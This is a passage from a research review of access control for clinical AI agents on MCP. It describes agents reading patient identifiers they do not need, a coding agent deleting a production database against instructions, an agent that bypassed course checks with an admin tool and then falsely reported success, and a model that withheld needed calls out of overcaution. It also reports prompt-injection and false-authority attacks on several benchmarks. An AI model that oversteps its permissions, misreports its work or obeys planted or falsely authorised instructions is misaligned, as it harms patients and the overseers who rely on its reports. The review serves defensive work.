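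SMART allows more precise filters in principle, such as one that limits results to a set of codes for diabetes-related tests. HL7 classes these filters as experimental because servers may have trouble supporting them consistently. Long lists of precise scopes can also be too large for some of the messages that carry them.

Scopes can't express some other limits, the most important of which is purpose. A token issued for a referral would work equally well for looking up the same patient out of curiosity. SMART has an "intent" field, but it specifies which screen an application should open and doesn't restrict anything. Scopes also don't limit where the information goes after the agent has read it.

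A scope grants or withholds access to a whole free-text note, whatever the note contains. A family doctor's note might include the name and diagnosis of the patient's sister, or mention an HIV result that the agent had no permission to look up. Removing such details requires software that processes the note before it reaches the model.

The record system may also apply limits that the agent can't see. SMART scopes never give an application more than the user's own permissions, and HL7 leaves each system to define those permissions. When a search touches records that the user isn't allowed to see, the server can refuse the search, or it can report success and leave those records out. Leaving them out may be the right choice for the patient's privacy, but it is risky when an agent writes letters. If the server withholds a condition from the problem list, the agent could tell the specialist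 that the patient has no history of it.

### A hospital in Tokyo

In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to real patient data at Keio University Hospital. The model answered the kinds of questions that the hospital's infection control team asks, such as which antibiotics a patient was receiving on a given day. The researchers limited its access through the way they built the tools and the network, and they describe no OAuth steps or SMART scopes.

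The agent had five tools. Four retrieved basic patient details, laboratory results, bacterial cultures and antibiotic treatments, and the fifth calculated kidney function. Each retrieval tool inserted the model's arguments into a database query the researchers had written in advance. The model could choose a patient and dates but could not write its own query, and none of the tools changed the record. They read from a copy that the hospital updated once a day, so the agent never accessed the system clinicians were using. The hospital sent data to the model over a private connection, under a contract that barred the model's provider from training on the data.

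This design limits the types of data well, but Masayoshi and colleagues describe no limit on which patients the agent could look up. The researchers put the correct patient ID in each prompt, and the model passed it to the tool as an argument. If the model had miscopied the ID, or if planted text had supplied another one, nothing in the published design would have stopped the tool from returning a different patient's results. A patient-level SMART token restricts access to one patient but allows fairly broad types of data. A clinic could combine the two by having the server take the patient's ID from the token rather than from the model.

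The tests covered six tasks for eight patients, with ten runs of each prompt. The model always chose the right tool, and it did almost perfectly on the four tasks that needed only one tool call. Most of its mistakes came from passing bad arguments to the tools or misreading the results. In one run, it requested almost four months of laboratory results when it needed only the most recent. The request matched 2,513 records, above the tool's limit of 1,000, so the tool rejected it. Such a limit caps the data one overly broad request can return, but an agent could get around it with several smaller requests.

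Restrictions on data access also prevented the agent from retrieving patients' age and sex, which it needed for the kidney calculation, so the researchers looked them up and added them to the prompts by hand. The model sometimes invented an answer when information was missing. In one case, it failed to find a recent blood test and returned 21.5, the example value in the prompt's formatting instructions. The study measured accuracy and did not test the system against attacks.

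### How much access deployed servers give

Few hospitals have published this much detail about their MCP servers. The larger studies look at servers open to the internet or at publicly available code, and most of these have nothing to do with health care. An internet scan would miss a server inside a hospital's private network, like the one in Tokyo. The studies do show what developers tend to build when nobody requires anything stricter, and a clinic may well install some of the same software.

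In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without a credential. Another 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

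Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the servers that required no credential and found that most were tests or demonstrations. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The company had left out authentication by mistake. A clinic could make the same mistake with a list of patients.

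A July 2026 audit, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), found an even higher rate of missing OAuth. Padilla searched eleven sources, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414, of which 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth. Some of those 380 used fixed tokens or keys, so not all of them were open to everyone. In the one scan where Padilla counted servers that required no credential at all, 106 of 464 (about 23%) required none.

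Padilla's method probably inflates the 91.8% figure, because the tests excluded servers that returned an authentication error on first contact. About 70% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' broader sample had no OAuth. Padilla also worked alone. Of the servers found in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, which suggests that many were short-lived experiments. Padilla blames the defaults more than individual developers. MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer, and the quickest way to put a server on the web still produces one without authentication.

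A server that uses OAuth may still implement it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers. Some let a stranger register a client and have authorization codes sent to any address, which is how the proxy attack begins. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account.

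But these 119 servers are a small and unusual part of the 2,428 that used OAuth. The researchers considered only servers that advertised dynamic registration, then excluded 316 that they could not get into because of company access controls. A well-run hospital's server would more likely be among those 316. The tests also predate the July revision, which discourages dynamic registration. The first version of MCP, from November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers, and MCP did not require each server to check whether a token was meant for it until June 2025. Zhou and colleagues think this rapid change may partly explain why practice is uneven.

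Two other studies examine what a server can do once someone has gained access to it. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned the code of 2,562 MCP applications for functions that use sensitive resources. It found network functions in 1,438 applications, system functions, such as those that run other programs, in 1,237, file functions in 613 and direct memory functions in 25. One tool for publishing blog posts could run system commands and copy files without restriction.

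The scan could not determine whether an application needed each function it contained, so these numbers include necessary uses, such as network access by a tool that fetches web pages. The finding matters mainly because such programs often run with all the privileges of the user who installed them and with little isolation from the rest of the computer.

Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, tried to measure excess privileges in MCP servers that work with SQL databases. From 10,862 MCP servers in two public collections, they identified 272 of this kind and obtained the code of 254. They compared the database privileges specified in each server's setup instructions with the operations its code performed, sorting both into three classes: reading, changing data, and administration. In 207 cases (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher class than the code needed. For 47 servers, they specified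 full control of the database, though 31 of those servers only read data or added new rows. The researchers also found working passwords or other credentials written into the code of 46 projects.

The comparison covers instructions and code, not live systems. A careful administrator may create an account with fewer privileges than the instructions call for, and some servers may run operations that do not appear in their code. Still, this study is probably the most relevant to a clinic, because someone who downloads a server to connect an agent to a database is likely to follow its setup guide.

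Ma and colleagues then built an example to show what the extra privileges allow. They gave a reporting server, which only needed to read data, an account with administrator rights. Planted text led the agent to send a command that deleted a table of users' names and email addresses. The database ran the command and logged it as a normal operation by an authorized account.

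## Telling the model its limits compared with enforcing them

A clinic that has given an agent too much access can narrow the agent's permissions or tell the agent what to leave alone. Telling it takes about a minute, because someone can add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's request, without changing the record system.

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls relying on instructions alone to limit a model "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one incident the paper describes, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. The agent still had permission to delete, so the instruction was the only obstacle. Attackers can persuade a model to ignore an instruction, but a model can also stop following one without an attacker, for instance after an ordinary error like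 a missing file.

Baracaldo accepts written instructions as guidance, since they can help a model plan sensibly, but it is a mistake to treat them as a control when a better one is available. A rule such as "this agent may not delete records" is precise enough for ordinary code to apply the same way every time, whereas only a model can apply a vague rule such as "don't flatter the user". Security engineers usually divide the code into two parts. A policy decision point decides whether the rules allow each request, and an enforcement point intercepts the request and carries out the decision. The clinic can then change a rule without rewriting the agent.

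Written limits are common in real products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies 14 policy layers in these products and finds that five depend on the model following its prompt, including the rules files of the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor. How firmly a rule holds depends largely on who writes it, because end users can usually only give the model written instructions, while the dependable mechanisms require a programmer or an administrator. A doctor who wants to restrict the referral agent may therefore have only the prompt to do it with.

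### A test with false identifiers

In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) ran 374,000 trials to measure how much a written rule protects patient identifiers. They generated 100 synthetic patients and replaced each patient's name, date of birth, social security number and other direct identifiers with traceable false values in the same format, which security researchers call canaries. If a canary appeared in an answer, the model must have got it from the tool that returned identifiers.

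The model had three tools. Two returned clinical details and laboratory results with identifiers and dates removed. The third, which Lee and colleagues call the PHI tool, returned ten types of identifier at once. Five of the nine tasks, such as staging a patient's kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, needed no identifiers. The other four asked for an identifier, such as a patient's record number.

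Each trial began with one of four system prompts:

- "Gather everything" told the model to use every record tool before answering. It served as a worst case.
- "No policy" was an ordinary prompt for a diagnostic assistant.
- "Plain instruction" told the model not to access direct identifiers unless strictly necessary.
- "Strict policy" set out an institution's rules, based on HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, and listed the PHI tool as restricted.

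The model always had some warning, even with no policy, because the PHI tool's description included an instruction to call it only when a task required identifying information.

The researchers also framed each request in up to seven ways. One was a plain request. The others presented the user as a senior medical auditor, demanded output in FHIR format, declared an emergency, told the model to ignore privacy constraints, told it to retrieve the full record first, or claimed that every tool call had been approved under a revised protocol.

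In the first phase of each trial, the model chose its tools and received the results. In the second, it could make no more calls and had to answer using those results. This let the researchers compare what the model had retrieved with what it disclosed. One full set had 22,000 trials. Three models completed five sets with different wordings, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 completed one each because of the cost.

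Lee and colleagues use two main measures, both for tasks that need no identifiers. The invocation rate is the share of trials in which the model called the PHI tool. The silent access rate is the share in which it called the tool but no canary appeared in the final answer. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about kidney disease and calls the PHI tool in ten of them, and canaries appear in four of those ten answers. The invocation rate is 10/200, or 5%. The silent access rate is 6/200, or 3%, and someone who read only the answers would miss those six calls.

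The first two columns of results below combine the three system prompts other than "gather everything".

| Model | Invocation rate | Silent access rate | Silent access rate, strict policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% with no policy, otherwise 0% | 0.5% with no policy, otherwise 0% | 0% |
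| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Written rules reduced unneeded calls. In DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS, the invocation rate ranged from 13.8% to 96.9% under "gather everything" and from 1.3% to 6.7% under the strict policy. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 20.9% to zero. But the strict policy never stopped all unneeded calls in the other three models, and a clinic that changes models could lose much of its protection even if its policy stays the same.

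### A claim of approval

All three of those models made the most unneeded calls overall when the user framed the request with an unsupported claim that a protocol had approved every call. Across the three milder prompts, they called the PHI tool in 43% to 76% of trials with that claim, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% with a plain request.

This doesn't show in the table's averages, which give each framing equal weight. Under the strict policy, Qwen's silent access rate was 6.2% overall, but 38.2% when the user claimed approval and zero with a plain request. GPT-OSS had no silent access under the same policy when the user claimed approval, and 38 of its 39 cases came from telling it to ignore privacy constraints. A dishonest user can keep using whichever framing works, so the rate for the worst framing is a better guide to risk than the average.

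Lee and colleagues also examined the reasoning that four of the models wrote before acting. In one trial under the strict policy, Qwen wrote that the PHI tool was restricted but that the user's instruction overrode the restriction, then called the tool. In 8% to 30% of the reasoning that preceded an unneeded call, depending on the model, the model wrote that it was about to access PHI. These figures are rough because raters agreed on that category only 54% of the time, and written reasoning may not reflect the real cause of a decision.

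When a receptionist says that a doctor has approved something, the statement may be true, and an agent may reasonably take it into account. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that contextual information can inform a decision without granting authority. If approval matters, the clinic needs to record it where the enforcement code can check it. A claim of approval in the conversation should at most prompt the code to check that record.

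### What caution costs

Claude Opus 4.8 never made an unneeded call, but under the plain instruction to access PHI only when strictly necessary, it omitted 15.4% of the calls that the identifier tasks required. A clerk with a legitimate request to confirm a patient's insurance number might get no answer from such an agent. A test that counted only unneeded calls would not detect these omissions.

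The extra access did not clearly improve the clinical answers. Another model graded them on a four-point scale without being told whether the PHI tool had been used, and average scores were about the same with or without it. The exception was DeepSeek, whose answers scored 0.86 points higher after a PHI call when the user claimed approval. At least part of that gap arose because a quarter of the runs without a PHI call failed, producing only the text of a tool call and no clinical answer. The graders didn't agree closely, so a small benefit remains possible.

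The comparisons between models are less reliable than those between prompts, because the models had different reasoning settings and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were each run only once. Separating identifiers from clinical data is much easier in an experiment than in a real chart, where a free-text note may name the patient in its first line. The test is also stricter than the law, which doesn't require a reason for each call.

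### Why checking the answer is not enough

Many privacy checks examine what an agent writes or sends. Under the strict policy, three models made unneeded PHI calls, and such a check would have missed between 48% and 93% of them, depending on the model. A good answer about kidney disease wouldn't include a social security number even if the agent had looked one up, so the final answer can't show that the agent accessed only what it needed.

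The same problem appears when nobody pressures the model. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 1,182 ordinary tasks and recorded what each tool returned. In one medical task, an agent needed a patient's blood glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. It could request those two fields or the complete record, which included a national identity number and a home address. Across all tasks, the agents took in data they did not need in 6.8% to 52% of cases. Agents that completed more tasks generally took in more unnecessary data.

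Zhang and colleagues define necessity strictly. They count information as unnecessary if it would only help confirm an answer, although a careful clinician might well want it. But few people would defend retrieving a home address to interpret a glucose result.

Adding a privacy instruction to the system prompt for five of the agents reduced the rate from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For all five, the rate stayed above half its original level. Warnings such as "confidential" inside the data were no more dependable. When questioned afterwards, five of the ten agents disclosed sensitive details more often in cases with such a warning than in cases without one. The cases also differed in other ways, so the warning may not have caused the increase.

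When several agents work together, a check on the final answer can miss data leaked in the messages between them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a harmless appointment confirmation but had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent that was verifying details. In 41.7% of the paper's 4,979 test runs, the final output was clean but messages or shared memory contained data that the task did not need. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4o, but a check on only the final answer would miss such leaks with any model.

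A hospital can find this kind of access in its logs if they record which agent made each call and for what task. But by then the data is already in the agent's prompt, where planted text could lead the agent to send it elsewhere. To prevent the access, the hospital's system has to check each call before the tool runs.

### Three gates

Lee and colleagues tested three such checks, which they call gates. They ran DeepSeek under the strict policy and collected 5,188 proposed calls to the PHI tool, of which 1,356 were unneeded and 3,832 were needed. Each gate then judged the same calls:

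- In the self-check, DeepSeek judged its own proposed calls.
- In the cross-check, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them.
- The fixed rule used no model. It allowed the call if the researchers had labelled the task as needing identifiers and blocked it otherwise.

The two models received the user's request, the policy, the tool's description, the proposed call and the reasoning DeepSeek wrote before making it. None of the gates received the identifiers themselves.

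| Gate | Unneeded calls allowed | Needed calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 0.89% (12 of 1,356) | 1.25% (48 of 3,832) |
| Cross-check | 0% | 0.57% (22 of 3,832) |
| Fixed rule | 0% | 0% |

Silent access fell from 3.72% of trials without a gate to 0.02% with the self-check and zero with the other two. When acting as the gate, DeepSeek rejected about 99% of the unneeded calls it had proposed as the assistant. The gate only had to answer one question using an explicit rule, while the assistant also had to satisfy a user.

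These scores are upper bounds, because the gates received the same definition of a necessary call that the researchers had used to label the tasks. The fixed rule read the labels themselves, so it could not have made a mistake. A working clinic would have no labels, so someone would have to write the definition, and requests such as "find out why this patient missed the appointment" might not fit it neatly.

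The test was also narrower than the earlier trials. The needed calls came only from plain requests and claims of an emergency, so the test did not measure how often the gates would block needed calls under the other framings. All 12 unneeded calls that the self-check allowed came from users who told the model to ignore its constraints, which suggests that some of the pressure on the assistant carried over to the gate. The test did not include planted instructions or agents that try again after a refusal.

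Code can always block a call that a gate rejects, but in the self-check and the cross-check a language model decides whether to reject it, so an attacker may be able to manipulate the model into approving the call. The cross-check at least requires the attacker to manipulate two different models, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege. However, it needs an extra model call and may send the user's request to a second company.

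Lee and colleagues recommend using a model to control access only when the software has to infer the task from free text. The referral agent does one known job, so its clinic could use a fixed rule instead. Lee and colleagues also want staff to be able to override a refusal, with each override logged, because staff who have no legitimate way past a block may find an unofficial one.

### Rules that depend on hidden facts

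A gate also needs the facts its rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file has a harmless title but contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see. Nothing the agent can read reveals this, so it shares the file.

Wu and Gong built 60 such cases and ran five models on them. The models broke the organization's rules in 95.3% of runs when the system prompt told them to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions. Adding general versions of the rules to the prompt lowered the figure to 40.7%, with a range from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. The prompt still did not identify which file was restricted or which contact had left, so even a model following the rules could only guess or hold back.

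A simple filter that searched visible content for terms such as "salary" caught about 40% of the violations. Software with access to the hidden facts caught 267 of 304 (88%) and raised only five false alarms. It had a complete and accurate map of the test organization, and few hospitals have such a map of themselves. Telling an agent to share only with current staff would not have helped if the agent relied on the Ontario hospital's outdated invitation list.

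### Hiding the tools

A clinic can hide tools that an agent should never use, instead of judging every call the agent makes. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this approach with written instructions, using a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers.

Uppala assembled 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe and GitHub, and labelled each by area, such as payments or analytics. Each of 200 test tasks was designed to get an agent from one area to use a tool from another. A quarter of the tasks named the forbidden operation directly, a quarter only implied it, a quarter claimed special authority, and the rest put a harmless step before it. Each task presented the model with 71 to 182 tools, depending on the areas involved.

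The researcher ran each task under three conditions. In the first, the model received tools from both areas without guidance. In the second, it received the same tools, and the system prompt listed every permitted tool by name and forbade all others "regardless of how the task is framed". In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

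| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5. When a user claimed to be the chief financial officer and told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000, the model chose the refund tool. Without guidance, it chose a forbidden tool in 96% of such tasks, and the allowlist reduced that to 22%.

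The proxy checks permissions at discovery, when the agent asks which tools exist, and again at invocation, when the agent calls one. At discovery, the proxy verifies a signed token that states the agent's role, looks up which areas the role may use, and returns only the tools in those areas. This keeps the model from considering other tools, but it doesn't stop someone who already knows a tool's name from calling it. A model can also write the name of a tool that was never on its list, either by inventing it or by copying it from planted text. The proxy therefore applies the same rule at invocation.

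The zeros in the table follow from the design, because a model can't select a tool that is missing from the list it receives. They would be the same for any model and any prompt. They don't measure misuse of permitted tools. If the referral agent has a tool for reading notes, the proxy will let it call that tool for the wrong patient, because preventing that requires a rule about the call's arguments.

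*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) divides the work the same way. The gateway checks whether an identity may reach a tool, and the system behind it checks whether that identity may access particular data. Uppala's proxy also depends on the tools being labeled correctly and on nobody stealing the key that signs the tokens or tampering with the tool registry.

The other percentages in the table probably overstate how often a current agent would choose a forbidden tool. All three models were small, and the test forced them to choose a tool every time, so they could not refuse or ask a question. In a separate test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools could not fulfil. With the allowlist in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool for 99% of the requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama.

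Hiding tools also had a side effect in that test. When Llama could see only its permitted tools, it called one of them for 71% of the requests that none of them could fulfil. In a clinic, an agent without a tool for sending letters might save the letter as a note and report that the job was done. On ordinary requests, hiding tools raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% with the allowlist to 82.1%, but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy never blocked a permitted call, and it took about 1.5 milliseconds to return a list of tools, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond.

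### Choosing more power than the task needs

An agent still has to choose among the tools it is allowed to use, and some may be far more powerful than others. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested how agents make this choice in 544 simulated scenarios (*When Lower Privileges Suffice*, 2026). Each scenario offered three standard tools and three with broader powers, and any of the six could complete the task alone. The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would succeed. The more powerful tools always worked on the first call.

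Yang and colleagues counted an agent as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B had the highest rate at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In the health care scenarios, rates ranged from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.6% for Qwen3-8B.

The better models chose powerful tools more often after standard tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool as its first step in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one after trying a single standard tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. In one scenario, a user asked a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to enroll a student in a biology course. The usual enrollment tool was briefly unavailable and returned an error message with an instruction to retry. The agent instead used an administrator's tool that skipped all the course's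 checks, then told the user that the enrollment had succeeded. Nobody had attacked the agent, and it had permission to use every tool it used.

General safety training did not stop models from choosing tools with more privileges than the task required. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after training that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's refusals rose from 0% to 79.5%, but its over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model's over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests appears to be a separate skill from choosing the narrowest tool for a harmless one.

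A system prompt that explained least privilege and told the agent to retry at the same level before escalating reduced over-privileged choices, but the effect weakened as failures accumulated. Training models to avoid unnecessary privilege worked better. Three small Qwen models first learned from examples of good choices, then practiced in simulated scenarios. They received the highest reward for finishing with standard tools, a small reward for trying all the standard tools before escalating, and a penalty for escalating too early. The rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9% to 27% for Qwen3-8B. The lowest rate was 18.9%, from a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at length. The trained models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on general tests.

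The best of these models still escalated too early in almost one in five scenarios. The training scenarios had the same structure as the test, with temporary errors that always cleared on a second call. Real systems fail less predictably, so the improvement could be smaller in practice.

A simpler approach is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran eight models on the same scenarios with a short label on each tool, such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 8/10". The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels about response times did not help. On most models, however, the privilege labels mainly delayed escalation until the agent had tried every standard tool once, even though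 a second attempt would have worked.

Labels combined with a least-privilege instruction did better. In the largest improvement, the share of scenarios that a model completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Parkinson and colleagues present the labels as a complement to enforcement. The labels have to come from a trusted source, because a malicious server could describe a dangerous tool as harmless.

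A clinic's simplest protection is to leave the administrator's tool out of the referral agent's permissions. When the record system goes down, the agent will have to report that it could not save the letter, and the doctor will have to wait.

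## Granting only the tools and arguments a task needs

A clinic can choose the referral agent's tools when it sets the agent up, but the patient and specialist change with every referral. Permissions set for each task can cover the patient and specialist too, by listing both the tools the agent may call and the values it may pass to them. Code outside the model checks every call against this list before the tool runs.

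Designs differ mainly in who writes the list of allowed tools and arguments, and whether it can change after the task starts. An administrator can write the list in advance for a known job. If the assistant takes any request, a language model usually writes the list from the user's words, ideally before the agent reads anything an outsider could have planted.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most studies of such permissions use the same test, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated settings: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Across these are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 attack cases. In each case, the attacker's instruction is in something the agent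 will probably read, such as the bill. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack reached its goal. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal.

AgentDojo has no clinical tasks. Its results can help a hospital compare kinds of permission, but they can't predict how often an attack on the hospital's own agent would succeed.

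The benchmark's simplest method of limiting permissions to the task is the tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model picks the tools that the request needs, and the program removes the rest. This lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%, largely because many tasks only require reading, whereas the attacks require writing or sending. The filter fails when the result of one call determines which tool the agent needs next, or when the task's own tools are enough for the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found the latter in 17% of their cases.

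### Rules about arguments

The tool filter either keeps a tool or removes it. In *Progent* (2025), Shi, He and colleagues describe a system that can also limit a tool's arguments. Each rule in a Progent policy names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value, a maximum or a text pattern. A policy for the referral agent might look like this, in simplified notation and with invented tool names:

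```
allow   read_problem_list   when patient == 347
allow   read_lab_results    when patient == 347
allow   read_notes          when patient == 347 and count == 1
allow   save_draft_letter   when patient == 347
allow   send_letter         when patient == 347
                            and recipient == "referrals@kidney.example"
forbid  send_letter         when attachments.length > 0
```

Progent checks each proposed call in a fixed order:

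1. It selects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the "forbid" rules. If the conditions of any of them hold, it blocks the call.
3. It tests the "allow" rules. If the conditions of any of them hold, the call goes ahead unchanged.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

By default, the agent then gets an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so it can continue with the rest of its work.

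Suppose a planted sentence in the latest note tells the agent to send the letter to a stranger. The recipient doesn't match the "allow" rule, so Progent blocks the call. It also blocks a request for patient 348's laboratory results. A call to delete a note fails because the policy has no rule for that tool.

### Changing the policy during a task

Progent uses a language model to write the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. At that point the model's input contains nothing an attacker could have planted, but it may also lack information needed to write the policy. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The agent finds out that it must summarize recent messages and post the summary on Slack only after opening the email. An attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger would arrive in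 the same way.

The model can therefore propose a new policy after a tool call. It first decides whether the call could justify a change, without seeing the result. If it could, the model reads the result and writes the new policy. A solver, which is a program that can prove whether a logical statement holds for every possible value, then compares the two versions. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the solver checks whether

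A(P_new) ⊆ A(P_old).

A new policy takes effect automatically if it permits nothing that the old one didn't. If it would permit any additional call, someone has to approve it. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can shrink but not grow, even if planted text has fooled the model that writes the policies. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

The solver can prove that a new policy is no wider than the one it replaces, but not that the first policy was narrow enough.

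### How many attacks Progent stopped

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to simulate a user who agrees to everything. The first policy, without updates, reduced attack success to 2.5%. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, generated policies reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

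Human involvement brought both figures to zero. People wrote the rules by hand for Agent Security Bench, and a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion for AgentDojo. That reviewer was assumed to be security-conscious and so would never allow payments to just anyone and would reject an attacker's address. A doctor approving a new recipient for a referral would likewise have to notice that a plausible clinic address was wrong.

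Two choices in the AgentDojo test matter for health care. The researchers always allowed read-only tools they considered non-sensitive, but few tools that read patient records would qualify. They also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but real hotel, because Progent doesn't try to stop attacks that stay within the task's permissions.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Progent with attacks that adapt to the defense. On the smaller GPT-4o-mini, 7.7% of these attacks succeeded. A text filter that had blocked every fixed attack on the same model let 28% of the adapted ones through.

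### Enforcing the list in a verified kernel

A flaw in the software around Progent could let an agent get past the policy. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, moved the check into seL4, a small operating system kernel. Computer-checked proofs show that, in certain configurations, a program running on seL4 can change only what its permissions cover. These permissions are capabilities, the mechanism that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy. Alhindi ran the agent in an isolated compartment with a separate channel for each function it could call, and the kernel refused calls to any function without a channel. The design also let Alhindi check a whole team of agents before the team ran.

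The experiment used AgentDojo's banking and Slack settings, with 249 attack cases and 37 tasks, each run three times on GPT-4o-mini. It compared an agent that had a channel for every function with one that had only the channels the task needed. The model was told about every function in both conditions, so only the permissions differed.

The attack success rate fell from 48% (358 of 747 runs) to 7% (52 of 747). The fooled model made 2,095 calls to functions that were not on its list, and the kernel blocked all of them.

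Alhindi also tested an attacker in full control of the agent by replacing the model with a script that made every call the attacker's goal required. The script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases when all functions were available. With the task's list, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks (73%) and 67 (27%) got through. The 27% figure is a better measure of what the list fails to block than the 7% figure, which also reflects how often this particular model failed to carry out an attack it could have completed.

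The limits seem to have prevented the agent from completing some tasks. Without an attack, it completed 58% of tasks with the limits and 68% when it had every function. Under attack, it completed 43% with the limits and 46% without them. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the study could easily have missed a real loss. Some tasks failed because the model chose a function it didn't need and the kernel blocked the call.

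The permissions came from AgentDojo's reference solutions, which list the functions that solve each task. This is a best case, because an administrator who had to decide before seeing the task would probably grant more. The prototype also ran on emulated hardware, in a configuration that the seL4 proofs don't cover.

### Attacks that stay within the permissions

Every attack that got past the kernel used only functions that the user's task needed. In the runs with a fooled model, about half of these attacks used the function for sending money, which the agent needed to pay the user's bill. The permission didn't specify who could receive the payment.

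These are in-scope attacks, and even a perfect list of functions does not stop them. An in-scope attack on the referral agent would send the right letter to the wrong recipient. The doctor asked the agent to write and send a letter, and every function it called was on the list, so the record system's log would show an ordinary referral.

Rules about arguments stop some of these attacks. The table shows what planted text could still make the referral agent do.

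| Attempted action | With a list of tools | With rules about arguments too |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a note | Refused | Refused |
| Read another patient's laboratory results | Allowed | Refused |
| Send the letter to a stranger | Allowed | Refused, if the policy already contains the right address |
| Send the specialist a letter with a false result | Allowed | Allowed |

The third row depends on where the address comes from. If the doctor selected it from the clinic's directory, the policy can include it from the start. If the agent has to find it in an old letter, whoever wrote or altered that letter can choose the recipient. The bill in AgentDojo has the same problem, because the account to pay is in the file. Tracking where each value came from can help. Preventing the false result in the last row would require checking the letter against the laboratory data, because the call itself is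 correct in every detail that a rule could specify.

### What each extra rule costs

A stricter policy stops more attacks, but it also refuses more legitimate calls. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured both effects. In its system, a model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a plan called an intent graph. Each step in the graph lists the permitted tools, any limits on their arguments, and the steps that must come first. Ordinary code then checks every call against the graph in a few millionths of a second. The model writes the graph before the agent reads any outside data, so text planted in that data can't add to it.

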